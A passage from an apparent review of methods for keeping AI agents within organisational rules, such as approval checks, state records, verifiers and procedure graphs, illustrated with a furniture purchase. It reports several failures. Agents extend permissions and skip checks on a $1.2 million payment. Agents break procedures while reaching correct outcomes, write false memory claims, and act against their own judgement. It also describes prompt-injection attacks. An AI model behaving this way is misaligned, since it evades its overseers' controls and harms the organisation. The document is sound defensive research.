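Choosing $B$ is difficult. Gamage suggests converting the turn at which compliance falls to 50% into tokens, which gives about 15,000 for Mistral Large 3. That is much too late for a rule that matters, and it is also an unreliable estimate of the halfway point. In the runs with added tool descriptions, Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points was already 50% at turn 5, when contexts averaged about 12,600 tokens. Mistral did not follow that ban reliably at any distance in Gamage's data. A company would have to measure $B$ with its own model and rules, by placing a rule at different distances from the action and recording how often the agent follows it. It would also have to check that repeating the rule restores compliance, because in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, restating an instruction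 reduced the deletions but did not end them.

For the purchase, the third condition makes $B$ almost irrelevant. The agent can compare chairs for an hour without seeing the approval rule, as long as it receives the rule just before placing the order. Distance matters more for rules that apply to everything the agent does, such as a ban on revealing customers' names, because no single action can serve as the trigger for sending these rules.

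### Rules at fixed checkpoints

Some systems apply rules at particular points in the work instead of repeating them before every call. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's version, which is part of the open-source agent CUGA. It has five types of policy, each with its own checkpoint.

| Policy type | When it acts | What it does |
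|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | before the agent starts | blocks a forbidden request |
| Playbook | during planning | adds step-by-step instructions to the system message |
| Tool Guide | before the agent uses a tool | adds guidance to the tool's description |
| Tool Approval | after the agent writes code that calls a tool | pauses the work until a person approves |
| Output Formatter | before the final answer | puts the answer into a required form |

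Playbooks and Tool Guides advise the agent, while Intent Guards and Tool Approvals block actions. Most policies apply when a trigger matches, such as a keyword, similarity in meaning, or a value in the agent's state. Tool Approvals instead apply when the code the agent has just written calls a listed tool.

In IBM's demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every customer contact, and an Intent Guard blocks the request. The researchers then simulate a paraphrase that gets past the guard. The agent writes code to delete a database, and Tool Approval pauses it. A paraphrase can avoid a trigger that depends on a request's wording, but the agent still has to call the tool. The purchasing company could put its approval rule in the order tool's description and add a Tool Approval policy for that tool. As published, Tool Approval matches the tool and not its arguments, so a manager would have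 to approve even an order for 50 euros.

Shlomov and colleagues tested the system on 27 insurance tasks and 26 office tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Insurance, without policies | Insurance, with policies | Office, without policies | Office, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 75 | 100 | 49 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70 | 96 | 29 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81 | 96 | 50 | 69 |

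The policies also raised token use in every case, and the smallest increase was about 50%. GPT-4.1's token use on the office tasks more than tripled, from 2.7 million to 8.8 million.

These are large improvements, but the policies came close to giving the agent the answers. In a further test on the office tasks, gpt-oss-120b completed an average of 12.0 of the 26 tasks with no policies, 18.7 with two and 20.3 with five. The five policies address mistakes the agent made on these same tasks. One is an instruction to divide a total by the number of job openings when a user asks for an average, and it fixed the only task that involves such an average. The results show that injected instructions can correct known mistakes, but not how well they work on new tasks. All five policies were Playbooks or Tool Guides, so the test did not measure blocking. The score counts completed tasks, most of which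 had little to do with limits on what the agent may do.

### Rules on request

An agent can also decide for itself when to look up rules. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) studied a coding agent with access to a store of a team's past decisions. Both work for Brief, the company that sells the store. They gave Claude Code eight programming tasks in an invented web application, with and without access to the store. One typical decision required every data export to use a particular logging function, for a security audit. The code contained the function but no indication that exports had to use it.

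With Brief, the agent earned 39 of 41 points (95%) for following the team's decisions, compared with 19 (46%) without it. Each task's score is an average of three runs. Using Brief cost 28% more in total and increased the time per task from five minutes to about 15.

Dillon and Varanasi emphasise decisions that can't be found in the code, where the agent without Brief scored 0%. That figure covers two decisions, to put new features behind a switch from a particular service and to use a particular library for configuration settings, and each came up in one task. The zero is unsurprising, because an agent will hardly ever follow a convention if it can't open the only place where the team recorded it. The agent without Brief also missed some decisions that were visible in the code. For example, it wrote no tests, although the code showed where they belonged.

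The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of three differences between the versions. With Brief, the agent retrieved the team's decisions, wrote a specification with explicit criteria before it began, and could ask questions while it worked. The criteria alone might explain part of the improvement. In one task, the agent without Brief found existing code for splitting a list of users into pages, concluded that the work was already done, and changed nothing. With Brief, it had 20 criteria to meet. The agent also had a time limit of 30 minutes with Brief but only 5 without it. Runs without Brief averaged about 5 minutes, so the limit may have cut some short.

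The study also lacks a version where the agent gets all 15 decisions at the start, though so few would fit easily into a file of starting instructions. The results therefore support giving an agent rules it can't otherwise see, but they don't show that it should look them up during the work.

Asking questions during the work helped an agent avoid a subtle error. For a bulk-delete feature, the agent without Brief used a logging function that didn't meet the audit requirement, while the agent with Brief asked about logging and learned which function to use. But an agent has to suspect that a rule exists before it can ask about it, and the agent that thought its task was finished had no reason to ask. Brief reduces the risk of missing a rule by searching before any coding begins, with 8 to 13 lookups per task. Zhu and colleagues' reason for loading constraints before a task starts is that an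 agent that discovers one halfway through may already have violated it.

Lookup on request therefore suits details that an agent can identify as missing, such as which manager approves furniture. It doesn't suit the approval rule itself, because an agent that hasn't received clause 4.2 will treat the order as ready to place. The software has to send that rule without a request from the agent.

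## Carrying verified facts from step to step

Software needs both the approval rule and the state record to decide whether the purchasing agent may order the chairs. It has to compare the proposed order with the record, which shows who has approved the order and for what amount.

### What goes into the record

Suppose the manager has just approved the 12,000-euro order. The system now has four kinds of information about the task, and some are more trustworthy than others.

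| Kind | Example | Proper use |
|---|---|---|
| Verified fact | The approval system shows the manager's approval of this order for 12,000 euros | meeting a rule's requirement |
| Task progress | Vendor chosen, approval received, order not yet placed | planning the next step |
| Open duty | File the invoice once the order has gone out | keeping the task open until someone files it |
| The model's own account | "Approval is sorted, so I can order now" | reading by an auditor |

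Only a verified fact should satisfy a rule's requirement. SecureGARD, the security framework by Xiong and colleagues, keeps two records for this reason. One holds the verified facts. The other, called the task state, lists completed actions, pending actions and unmet requirements, and includes a copy of the facts for the model to read. The task state helps the model plan but can't authorise anything. Its unmet requirements cover only what a delayed action still needs, so a later duty, such as filing the invoice, needs a separate register like the one in AgenticRei.

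### Rules as functions of the path

Kaptein and colleagues write every rule, which they call a policy, as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate policy $j$. The function has four inputs:

| Input | Meaning | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | the agent's identity, with its registered purpose, owner and risk class | the purchasing agent |
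| $P_i$ | the path so far: every completed step, with its type, input and output | vendor checked, approval received |
| $s^*$ | the proposed action, with its type and input | place an order for 12,000 euros |
| $\Sigma$ | facts that the organisation keeps about all its agents | another agent has already spent part of the same budget |

The proposed action has no output yet, because the check comes before the action runs. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor can enter the same inputs later and get the same result. The approval rule becomes:

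$$\pi_{\text{approval}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s^* \text{ is an order above 10,000 euros and } P_i \text{ has no approval that covers it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper's own example checks only whether any human approval appears in the path before a high-risk agent takes an external action. It doesn't check whether the approval covers that action, so an approval for one order would let through any other.

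Ordinary access permissions are a special case of this function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Instructions in the model's context don't fit the function, because they make violations less likely without evaluating any particular action.

Some policies return values between 0 and 1. A policy against data leaks, for example, can return a higher value the more confidential the data that the agent has already read. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results into one score for the step:

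$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If violations are independent, this is the probability that at least one occurs. The score rises quickly with the number of policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a score of 0.64, which could stop an action that each policy alone would have allowed. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the software they describe uses the values as severity ratings because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments. These weaknesses matter little for the approval rule, which returns only 0 or 1.

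### The purchase in SecureGARD

SecureGARD divides its knowledge into an ontology that applies to every task and a set of facts specific to one task. The ontology describes what each kind of action requires, establishes, invalidates or observes. While the agent works, the software can change the facts but not the ontology.

When the model proposes a tool call, the software first translates it into an action that the ontology covers, such as "place order", with the vendor and the amount in their proper roles. Then it computes what is missing:

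$$M_t = \mathrm{Req}(x_t) \setminus \mathrm{State}(\mathcal{A}_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the translated action, $\mathrm{Req}(x_t)$ is the set of states it requires, and $\mathrm{State}(\mathcal{A}_t)$ is the set of states that the verified facts support at step $t$. The backslash removes the second set from the first, so $M_t$ contains the required states that the verified facts do not yet support. An action outside the limits of the user's request is forbidden whatever $M_t$ contains. Any other action is ready if $M_t$ is empty and waiting otherwise, and only ready actions run.

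After a successful action, the software updates the facts:

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = (\mathcal{A}_t \setminus \mathrm{Inv}(x_t)) \cup \mathrm{Est}(x_t) \cup \mathrm{Obs}(x_t, o_t)$$

It removes the facts that the action invalidates, then adds those that the action establishes and those that the tool's output $o_t$ confirms. The purchase could go like this:

| Proposed action | Missing | Decision | Change to the facts |
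|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the vendor | nothing | ready | add "vendor is on the approved list" |
| Place the order, 12,000 euros | manager's approval | waiting | none |
| Request approval and read the reply | nothing | ready | add "manager approved 12,000 euros" |
| Accept the vendor's new price, 14,000 euros | nothing | ready | remove the approval |
| Place the order, 14,000 euros | manager's approval | waiting | none |
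| Request approval again and read the reply | nothing | ready | add "manager approved 14,000 euros" |
| Place the order, 14,000 euros | nothing | ready | add "order placed" |

SecureGARD's relations connect whole classes of action and state, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that these relations can't yet express richer conditions. In the example, a plain link from "place order" to "manager's approval" would therefore apply to a 50-euro order too. To limit the rule to orders above 10,000 euros, the company would need a separate class for them and software that puts each order in the right class.

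An approval that also includes the order and the amount can't satisfy the requirement for a more expensive order, even if nobody has recorded that a new price invalidates approvals. SecureGARD ties facts to specific details in the same way. In one example, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, but an attacker's email gives a different address and claims that someone has already verified it. A claim in an email can't become a verified fact, so the agent's call to send the file has to wait. According to the ontology, a contact lookup can supply the missing fact. The lookup returns Dora's real address, and SecureGARD then forbids the original call.

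The update formula runs only after the agent's own actions. If the manager withdraws the approval while the agent is comparing delivery dates, the old approval stays among the facts until the agent checks the approval system again. The company should have software recheck that system just before an order goes out.

### Tests with attackers

Xiong and colleagues tested SecureGARD on AgentDojo, ASB and AgentDyn, three benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. They derived part of the ontology from AgentDojo training tasks and then froze it. The table compares SecureGARD with an undefended agent and with DRIFT, a defence that uses rule checks and isolates injected text. All figures are percentages.

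| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks: undefended | DRIFT | SecureGARD | Tasks completed under attack: undefended | DRIFT | SecureGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 27.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 61.6 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 69.9 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| ASB, GPT-4o-mini | 49.1 | 4.7 | 0 | 37.7 | 28.5 | 32.5 |
| ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash | 10.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 22.3 |
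| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 3.1 | 0 | 35.7 | 20.3 | 22.5 |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 69.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |

No attack succeeded against SecureGARD, and it completed more tasks under attack than DRIFT in all six settings. But the drop in completed tasks compared with no defence varies greatly. On AgentDyn with Qwen3.8-Flash, only 2.2% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, yet SecureGARD cut completed tasks from 69.6% to 21.2%. AgentDyn has unfamiliar tools and dependencies, which may be why an ontology from another benchmark fits it badly.

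The state record accounts for only part of SecureGARD's success in stopping attacks. In 421 of 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini, SecureGARD altered suspicious material before the model read it. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs, and the check on actions stopped such a proposal in 13. At least one such action got through in 26 runs, though no attacker achieved the goal. Turning off the comparison of actions with verified facts raised attack success only to 0.21%, but it lowered the share of tasks completed under attack by 10.7 percentage points. The benchmarks measure resistance to attackers, so they are indirect evidence about a company's own approval rules.

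The "waiting" decision helps the agent complete more tasks. SecureGARD keeps the order and its missing requirement in the task state, so the model can request the approval and return to the same order. After a plain refusal, it might give up or start again with another vendor. The approval request goes through the same checks as any other action, and the software checks the order again when the approval arrives. With this recovery turned off, the agent's task completion rate was 8.3 points lower without attacks and 9.8 points lower under attack. Attack success was zero either way, so refusing outright added no security.

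### A graph of what influenced what

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), first released as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, describes FORGE, a system that records events in a graph. The nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an arrow runs from each event to any later event it may have influenced. People write the rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from stored ones, and a rule can follow the arrows back from a proposed action. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both a confidential file and untrusted text may have influenced it.

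This makes it possible to check whether an approval belongs to this particular order when several agents are receiving approvals at the same time. Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar rule on a team of agents that assesses the side effects of drugs. An agent needs a supervisor's approval before it queries a US government database of drug labels, and the approval counts only for the session in which the agent obtained it. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. FORGE blocked 40 queries, after which the agents registered for approval and tried again. This raised the average cost of a run from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

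The order of events can also show when a fact has lapsed. In another demonstration, FORGE lets a coding agent publish its code only after security scans that cover every recent edit. If the agent edits a file after the scan, the scan no longer covers the code, so nobody has to write a separate rule that edits invalidate scans. A purchasing company could treat a new price the same way.

Within a single agent, however, FORGE's graph is coarse because it assumes that each message from a model depends on everything in the model's context. One untrusted document therefore taints whatever the agent does next. On AgentDojo with no attack, the agent completed 33.2% of tasks under a strict policy built on this assumption, compared with 83.7% without FORGE. It completed 62.5% under a more selective policy, which checks whether the user requested the action and where the action's target came from.

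### A memory that the model helps to write

*ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser kind of record for an agent that serves many people in one organisation. A model divides each task into subtasks and marks which ones need the results of others. Software sorts the subtasks so that, for example, "get approval" comes before "place order". The software copies the accumulated memory into the model's context before each subtask and writes the new results back to memory afterwards. Depending on the task, the memory is either a set of fields or a running summary that a model revises.

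Using GPT-4o-mini, Org-Agent correctly answered 44.0% of the 745 questions about long group conversations in GroupMemBench, compared with 38.8% for the best competing memory system and 37.7% for a plain keyword search. On questions about facts or decisions that someone had later revised, it answered 29.0% correctly, the best result of any method. A purchasing agent that confused old and new prices that often would still be too unreliable to use.

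On MUSES-Bench, where one agent handles requests from several users with different authority, Org-Agent raised the average score of three models by 4.2 to 8.3 points, but some of the results on access to information got worse. With Qwen3-32B, the share of unauthorised users kept from protected information fell from 64.3% to 47.5%. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of authorised users who received what they asked for fell from 65.0% to 56.5%. Org-Agent gives the model the access rules and the memory but leaves the decision to it.

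The memory's own contribution is also unclear, because Zhuang and colleagues removed it together with two search tools. Removing all three lowered the average score by 3.6 points on GroupMemBench and 5.3 on MUSES-Bench.

### Blocking as well as advising

Models sometimes act against their own judgement, as well as breaking rules they can recite. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model correctly judges that a rule blocks an action but still prefers that action when choosing its next step. They gave three open-weight models the same scenarios both as a question about whether to allow the action and as a choice between tool calls.

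The models still had the relevant information when they chose an action. A simple classifier, trained on a model's internal states while it judged an action, could still detect signs of the violation while the model chose one. When the researchers altered those internal states to push the judgement towards "block", at the standard strength, the model's choice of action shifted by at most 3.6% as much as it did under an alteration aimed directly at the choice. So asking the model "is this allowed?" is a weak safeguard if the system then trusts the model to act on its own answer. Chen and colleagues measured preferences between scripted tool calls in models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, which leaves open how often the largest models behave this way in real work.

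Palumbo and colleagues measured how much blocking actions helps stronger models on τ²-Bench, a customer service simulation. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the full written policy in their context throughout. In half of the runs, FORGE also checked each action and returned a reason when it blocked one. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline gain came from the 33 of 150 model-task combinations in which FORGE blocked an action, where success rose by 31 percentage points. Gemini's success rate on airline tasks fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

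Their AgentDojo tests cover advice and blocking separately and together. The advice simply repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, and the blocking used the more selective policy.

| Defence | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 56.9 |
| Reminder | 14.1 | 72.5 |
| Blocking | 1.7 | 49.4 |
| Reminder and blocking | 0.9 | 63.8 |

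Blocking helped most in stopping attacks, and the reminder helped most in keeping the agent on task. The purchasing company has the same reason to use both. An agent that has read clause 4.2 can ask for approval before it proposes the order, which avoids a refusal and a second attempt. If the agent ignores the clause, the check still stops the order.

The check can stop only what passes through it. On AgentDojo, FORGE blocked the forbidden calls, but the attacks that still succeeded worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't inspect. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent that can write and run code might call a tool directly and avoid the check. They also recommend stopping all actions if the checking software fails, at least where regulators demand guarantees. For fuzzy rules, such as the one about a polite tone, the company has to rely mainly on advice.

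### False entries that persist

Blocking also depends on the record being true. Suppose software misreads the manager's reply and records an approval for 120,000 euros. Until someone corrects the record, the check will pass an order for 14,000 or 90,000 euros, and the log will show a valid approval each time.

*MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in the memory of an agent that works with text and images. False values raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points. 80% of the false values were still in memory at the end of the conversation, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the false record. When the researchers asked a model to find the fault without telling it that the answer was wrong, it found nothing in two thirds of these cases. A false value looks like ordinary evidence, so rereading the memory is a weak check.

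An agent's error may not become visible until many steps after it occurs. In 71 of the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined, the first thing to go wrong was the agent's plan or its knowledge of the task. In one collection of runs, the first visible symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps after the original error, and the longest gap was 126 steps. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how an incorrect claim can also survive in memory when a model repeatedly revises its own summary.

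The purchasing company can limit the damage by storing each fact's source, such as the approval system's reference number, so that the last check before an order can use the original record.

### Approvals that grow beyond their scope

A record can also generalize too far from something true. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had Claude models carry out small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. A model that graded 599 of these notes rated 93% of them broader than what the user had said. In one, the agent wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions, including deletions.

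The researchers then gave the notes to agents in new sessions with much higher stakes. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this failure, so the rates don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use.

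More careful notes would help but wouldn't solve the problem. When the agents received the original conversation instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs. The conversation contained the user's exact permission, and the agents themselves extended it beyond what the user had allowed.

A company can take this decision away from the agent by storing permissions as structured entries with limits. *MasDrift* (2026) describes software that turns a user's request into one rule for each tool. The rule specifies the object, content, operation and recipient that the user has authorised, and whether the agent may use the tool now, after approval or never. If a rule is missing or malformed, the agent has to ask the user. A model writes these rules, so some may be too broad, but a blocking check can apply them as written. FORGE's approvals are narrower because they expire with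 the agent's session.

### Correct decisions that lead to a violation

An agent can make a wrong decision even when the whole record is true and every earlier decision was right. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported this effect in 13 open-weight models small enough to run on one graphics processor. One of the paper's tasks closely resembles the company's purchases. An agent works through ten refund requests, and those above a limit need a manager's approval. The seventh is above the limit and has no approval. In one version of the queue, the third request is an ordinary refund. In the other, it is also above the limit but has a manager's approval, so the agent is right to pay it.

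Other queues involved deleting files under a legal hold and removing software packages that were still in use. The table shows how often some of the models avoided the violation at the seventh item.

| Model | After an ordinary item (%) | After a correctly approved exception (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5 | 76.6 |
| granite-4.2-8B | 94.8 | 85.9 |
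| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 98.9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100 | 99.7 |

These are the settings where each model showed the largest effect, so they are close to a worst case. Repeated requests increase the chance of a release. When the researchers sent the same queue ten times, each in a new session, Nemotron released the restricted item at least once in about 75% of cases after the exception, compared with 18% after an ordinary item.

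The models seem to copy their earlier action. When the researchers edited the history so that the agent had skipped the approved item, it became more likely to skip the restricted one too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. The agents were also more likely to pay a restricted refund when its amount was close to that of the approved one. Of the models asked for a verdict before the call, most answered that the restricted item was allowed. Their judgement was wrong, unlike in the cases Chen and colleagues studied, so asking the agent to check its own decision may not catch the mistake.

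A memory that the model writes can also contain errors. After deleting a file that was still under a legal hold, one agent wrote in its summary that the legal department had released the holds. Any later step that relied on this summary would start from a false claim.

The main tests did not state the restriction and turned off the models' extended reasoning, and both choices probably make the effect larger. But the effect also appeared on τ²-Bench, where the policy contained the rule and four models could reason at length. All four made a forbidden change more often just after a similar, allowed change.

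Tian and colleagues compared several remedies. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested, though they point out that a system that knows the true status could simply block the action. Restating the rule helped less where they tried it. Telling the agent to check each status worked in one of two experiments. Having the same model judge each release in a fresh context worked for six of seven models, but it required an extra call each time and led the agent to ask the user more questions. They also trained eleven of the models on the decisions of a model that rarely made the mistake, and those models then avoided it between 99.9% and 100% of the time on new examples of the same tasks.

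For the purchasing agent, the cheapest of these remedies is to list the status of every order separately in the injected state. Suppose it has just bought desks with a manager's approval and now turns to the chairs. The line "manager's approval received" would leave it to work out which order the approval covers. The software can write this instead:

```
Desks, 12,000 euros: a manager approved this order.
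Chairs, 12,500 euros: no manager has approved this order.
```

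## Tracking the agent's position in a required procedure

A status line for each order tells the purchasing agent what is still missing, but some rules also prescribe the order of the work. Suppose the company's handbook has this procedure for buying furniture:

```
check that the vendors are on the approved list
  then collect quotes from three of them
  then negotiate with the cheapest
  then get a manager's approval
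  then place the order
  then confirm that the vendor has accepted it
```

The agent may not negotiate until it has all three quotes, because a vendor that learns a competitor's price can adjust its own. An agent that starts negotiating after the first quote and collects the other two later still ends up with three quotes, an approval and a purchase order, and the purchase order doesn't show that it negotiated too early.

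### Right outcomes by the wrong route

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run in which the agent reaches the correct end state but breaks mandatory rules on the way. In *BABA-Bench*, the test of agents that act for patients, agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule of procedure in 254 of those 921. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% in the easiest situations to 45% in the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, but broke a rule in 36% of its completed runs.

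*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher share for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of 58 customer-service conversations with a perfect score, 48 contained at least one violation of procedure. Some violations were minor, such as the 11 instances in which the agent did a calculation itself instead of using the required calculator tool.

### Why a check on the final action can come too late

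One way to catch violations is to check every action that changes data. *PolicyGuard* (unrelated to the study of confidentiality agreements with the same name) describes such a system for customer service. When the agent proposes a tool call that would change data, a second model, the verifier, checks the call against the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It either allows the call or blocks it with feedback on what is missing. The verifier needs the conversation to do this. In a version without the checklist, agents completed 26% of runs that required a permitted change. When the researchers also hid the messages between agent and customer from the verifier, agents completed none of the 104 runs.

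A check at this point works well for requirements that the agent can meet in any order before it acts, such as getting a manager's approval. But if the agent has already told a vendor a competitor's price, the check can't undo the disclosure.

A check that runs before an action also can't enforce duties that follow it. In one telecom procedure, an agent handling an overdue bill may take the payment only after the customer accepts a payment request, and must then verify that the bill has been paid before telling the customer so. When a customer's phone has lost its connection, the agent may only have to give the customer instructions, so there may be no data-changing call to check.

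Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, who also built PolicyGuard, turn this point into a theorem. Assume a perfect verifier whose refusals the agent can't bypass. The verifier can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure if and only if software consults it before every action with which the agent could first depart from the procedure. Let $D$ be the set of possible first departures. Each one is a pair of a correct history and an action that would make correct completion impossible. Let $C_S$ be the departures that come up for a check in time under schedule $S$. The condition is then

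$$C_S = D$$

If the schedule covers every first departure, the verifier stops each one, so the agent never leaves the procedure. But if the schedule misses one, the agent can take that action, and no later action can put the history back in order.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, but the purchasing company can use it to judge whether a guard on the order tool is enough. The guard is enough only if placing the order is the first point at which the agent can go wrong. For the furniture procedure, the company would also have to check the emails the agent sends to vendors.

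### How PolicyGuide follows a request

PolicyGuide, the system that Kang and colleagues built around this idea, first turns the policy into a graph of steps. Its links show which step may come next, whereas the graph of rules described earlier links each rule to the actions it governs. GPT-5.4 reads the policy and the list of tools, works out what kinds of request customers can make, writes a sequence of steps for each kind, and joins the sequences into one graph. Each node specifies who acts, what they should do and what evidence shows that the step is complete. Every tool that changes data gets an authorisation node, preceded by its prerequisites and followed by a check of the result.

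A program then tests whether the agent can reach every step, whether the tools named in the graph exist, and whether each data-changing tool has an authorisation node. It flagged one possible error, that the telecom graph had no path to a tool for turning off roaming. The graph was correct, because the policy only allows the agent to turn roaming on. The researchers also compared the graphs with the policies by hand, but didn't edit the graphs. The airline graph has 158 nodes, the retail graph 104 and the telecom graph 127.

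While the agent works, a verifier runs after each message from the customer and before the agent replies. Each run is a single call to a model, which does the following:

1. It matches the conversation to the list of open requests. A new request starts at the beginning of the graph, and a continuing one keeps its saved position.
2. From that position, it judges each step in turn. A fact counts only if a tool result confirms it, while a choice or consent counts if the customer has stated it.
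3. It stops at the first step that is not complete and writes an instruction for that step.

Software then saves the new positions and adds the instruction to the agent's context. PolicyGuide supplies the next step before the model proposes an action, whereas Xiong and colleagues' SecureGARD determines what is missing after the model has proposed one.

In one airline example, a customer asks for a seat on a specific flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the agent immediately calls the booking tool. PolicyGuide instead has it ask for the customer's ID and then look up the account. PolicyGuide authorises the booking only after the agent has also collected the trip details, searched for the flight, settled payment, baggage and insurance, and got the customer's confirmation. In the furniture purchase, if only one quote were on record, a verifier would pass the vendor check, stop at the quotes,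 and tell the agent to collect the other two before discussing prices with anyone.

### Results on τ²-bench

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that simulates customer service. A model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for using a database. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to guide the customer in using them. The score depends mainly on the final state of the database or the phone, and for some tasks also on what the agent told the customer.

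A company needs an agent that succeeds every time, so the main measure is Pass^4, the share of tasks that the agent completes in all four of four runs. The general formula for a task with $c$ successes in $n$ runs is

$$\mathrm{Pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. With $n = k = 4$, a task counts as 1 if all four runs succeed and as 0 otherwise. An agent with a 90% chance of success in every run, independent of the others, would have a Pass^4 of only 0.66.

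The table shows Pass^4 when GPT-5.4 is both agent and verifier. The second column gives the number of requirements in each policy that the agent must meet in a particular order.

| Tasks | Ordered requirements | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 2 of 43 | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail (114) | 1 of 28 | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom (114) | 27 of 50 | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |
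| Mean | | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

About 70% of the rise in the mean comes from telecom. On retail, PolicyGuide completed only two more tasks than the unguided agent, which could easily be chance, and its lead over PolicyGuard on airline tasks could also be chance. Kang and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the policies are structured. Retail rules are mostly conditions that the agent can check in any order just before it acts, while the telecom manual is a sequence of diagnoses, repairs and new tests. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three policies, which the researchers classified themselves, and telecom also had the most room for improvement.

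How much PolicyGuide improves results on the telecom tasks depends heavily on the setup. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model completes 98.9% of the telecom tasks at its highest reasoning setting and 64.3% with reasoning off. Kang and colleagues' unguided agent completed 38.4% in single runs. Differences in reasoning effort, instructions or the simulated customer probably account for the gap. PolicyGuide can do little to raise the completion rate of an agent that already completes nearly every task, though such an agent may still skip steps.

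Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations from the benchmark and found that the simulated customer had made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. These errors lower Pass^4 regardless of what the agent does. Sierra says in *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* that it has since corrected many of the tasks.

### The graph or the verifier?

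PolicyGuide adds both a graph and an outside verifier, and Kang and colleagues tested each without the other. In one variant, the agent had the graph in its instructions and no verifier. In the other, the verifier ran on the usual schedule but worked from the original policy text instead of the graph. The figures are again Pass^4, for 40 retail tasks and 40 telecom tasks.

| Tasks | Neither | Graph in the agent's instructions | Verifier with the policy text | Graph and verifier |
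|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 0.575 | 0.350 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| Telecom | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.675 |

In all three domains, the combination gained more than the two parts did separately. The difference was largest in the 19 telecom tasks that required a permitted change. The agent reliably completed one with neither part, one with the graph alone, one with the verifier alone, and 13 with both. A verifier that works from the policy text has neither the graph nor a saved position in it, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the graph's content from that of the saved position.

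The retail gain of 0.150 seems to be specific to the smaller set, since PolicyGuide reliably completed six more of these 40 tasks than the unguided agent, but only two more of the full 114. Kang and colleagues don't explain why the graph alone made the retail results so much worse. Barres and colleagues found something similar in a different test, where a policy text with more detailed procedures helped older models slightly in normal use but hurt them when they already had the correct list of tool calls. They suspect the extra text confused the models.

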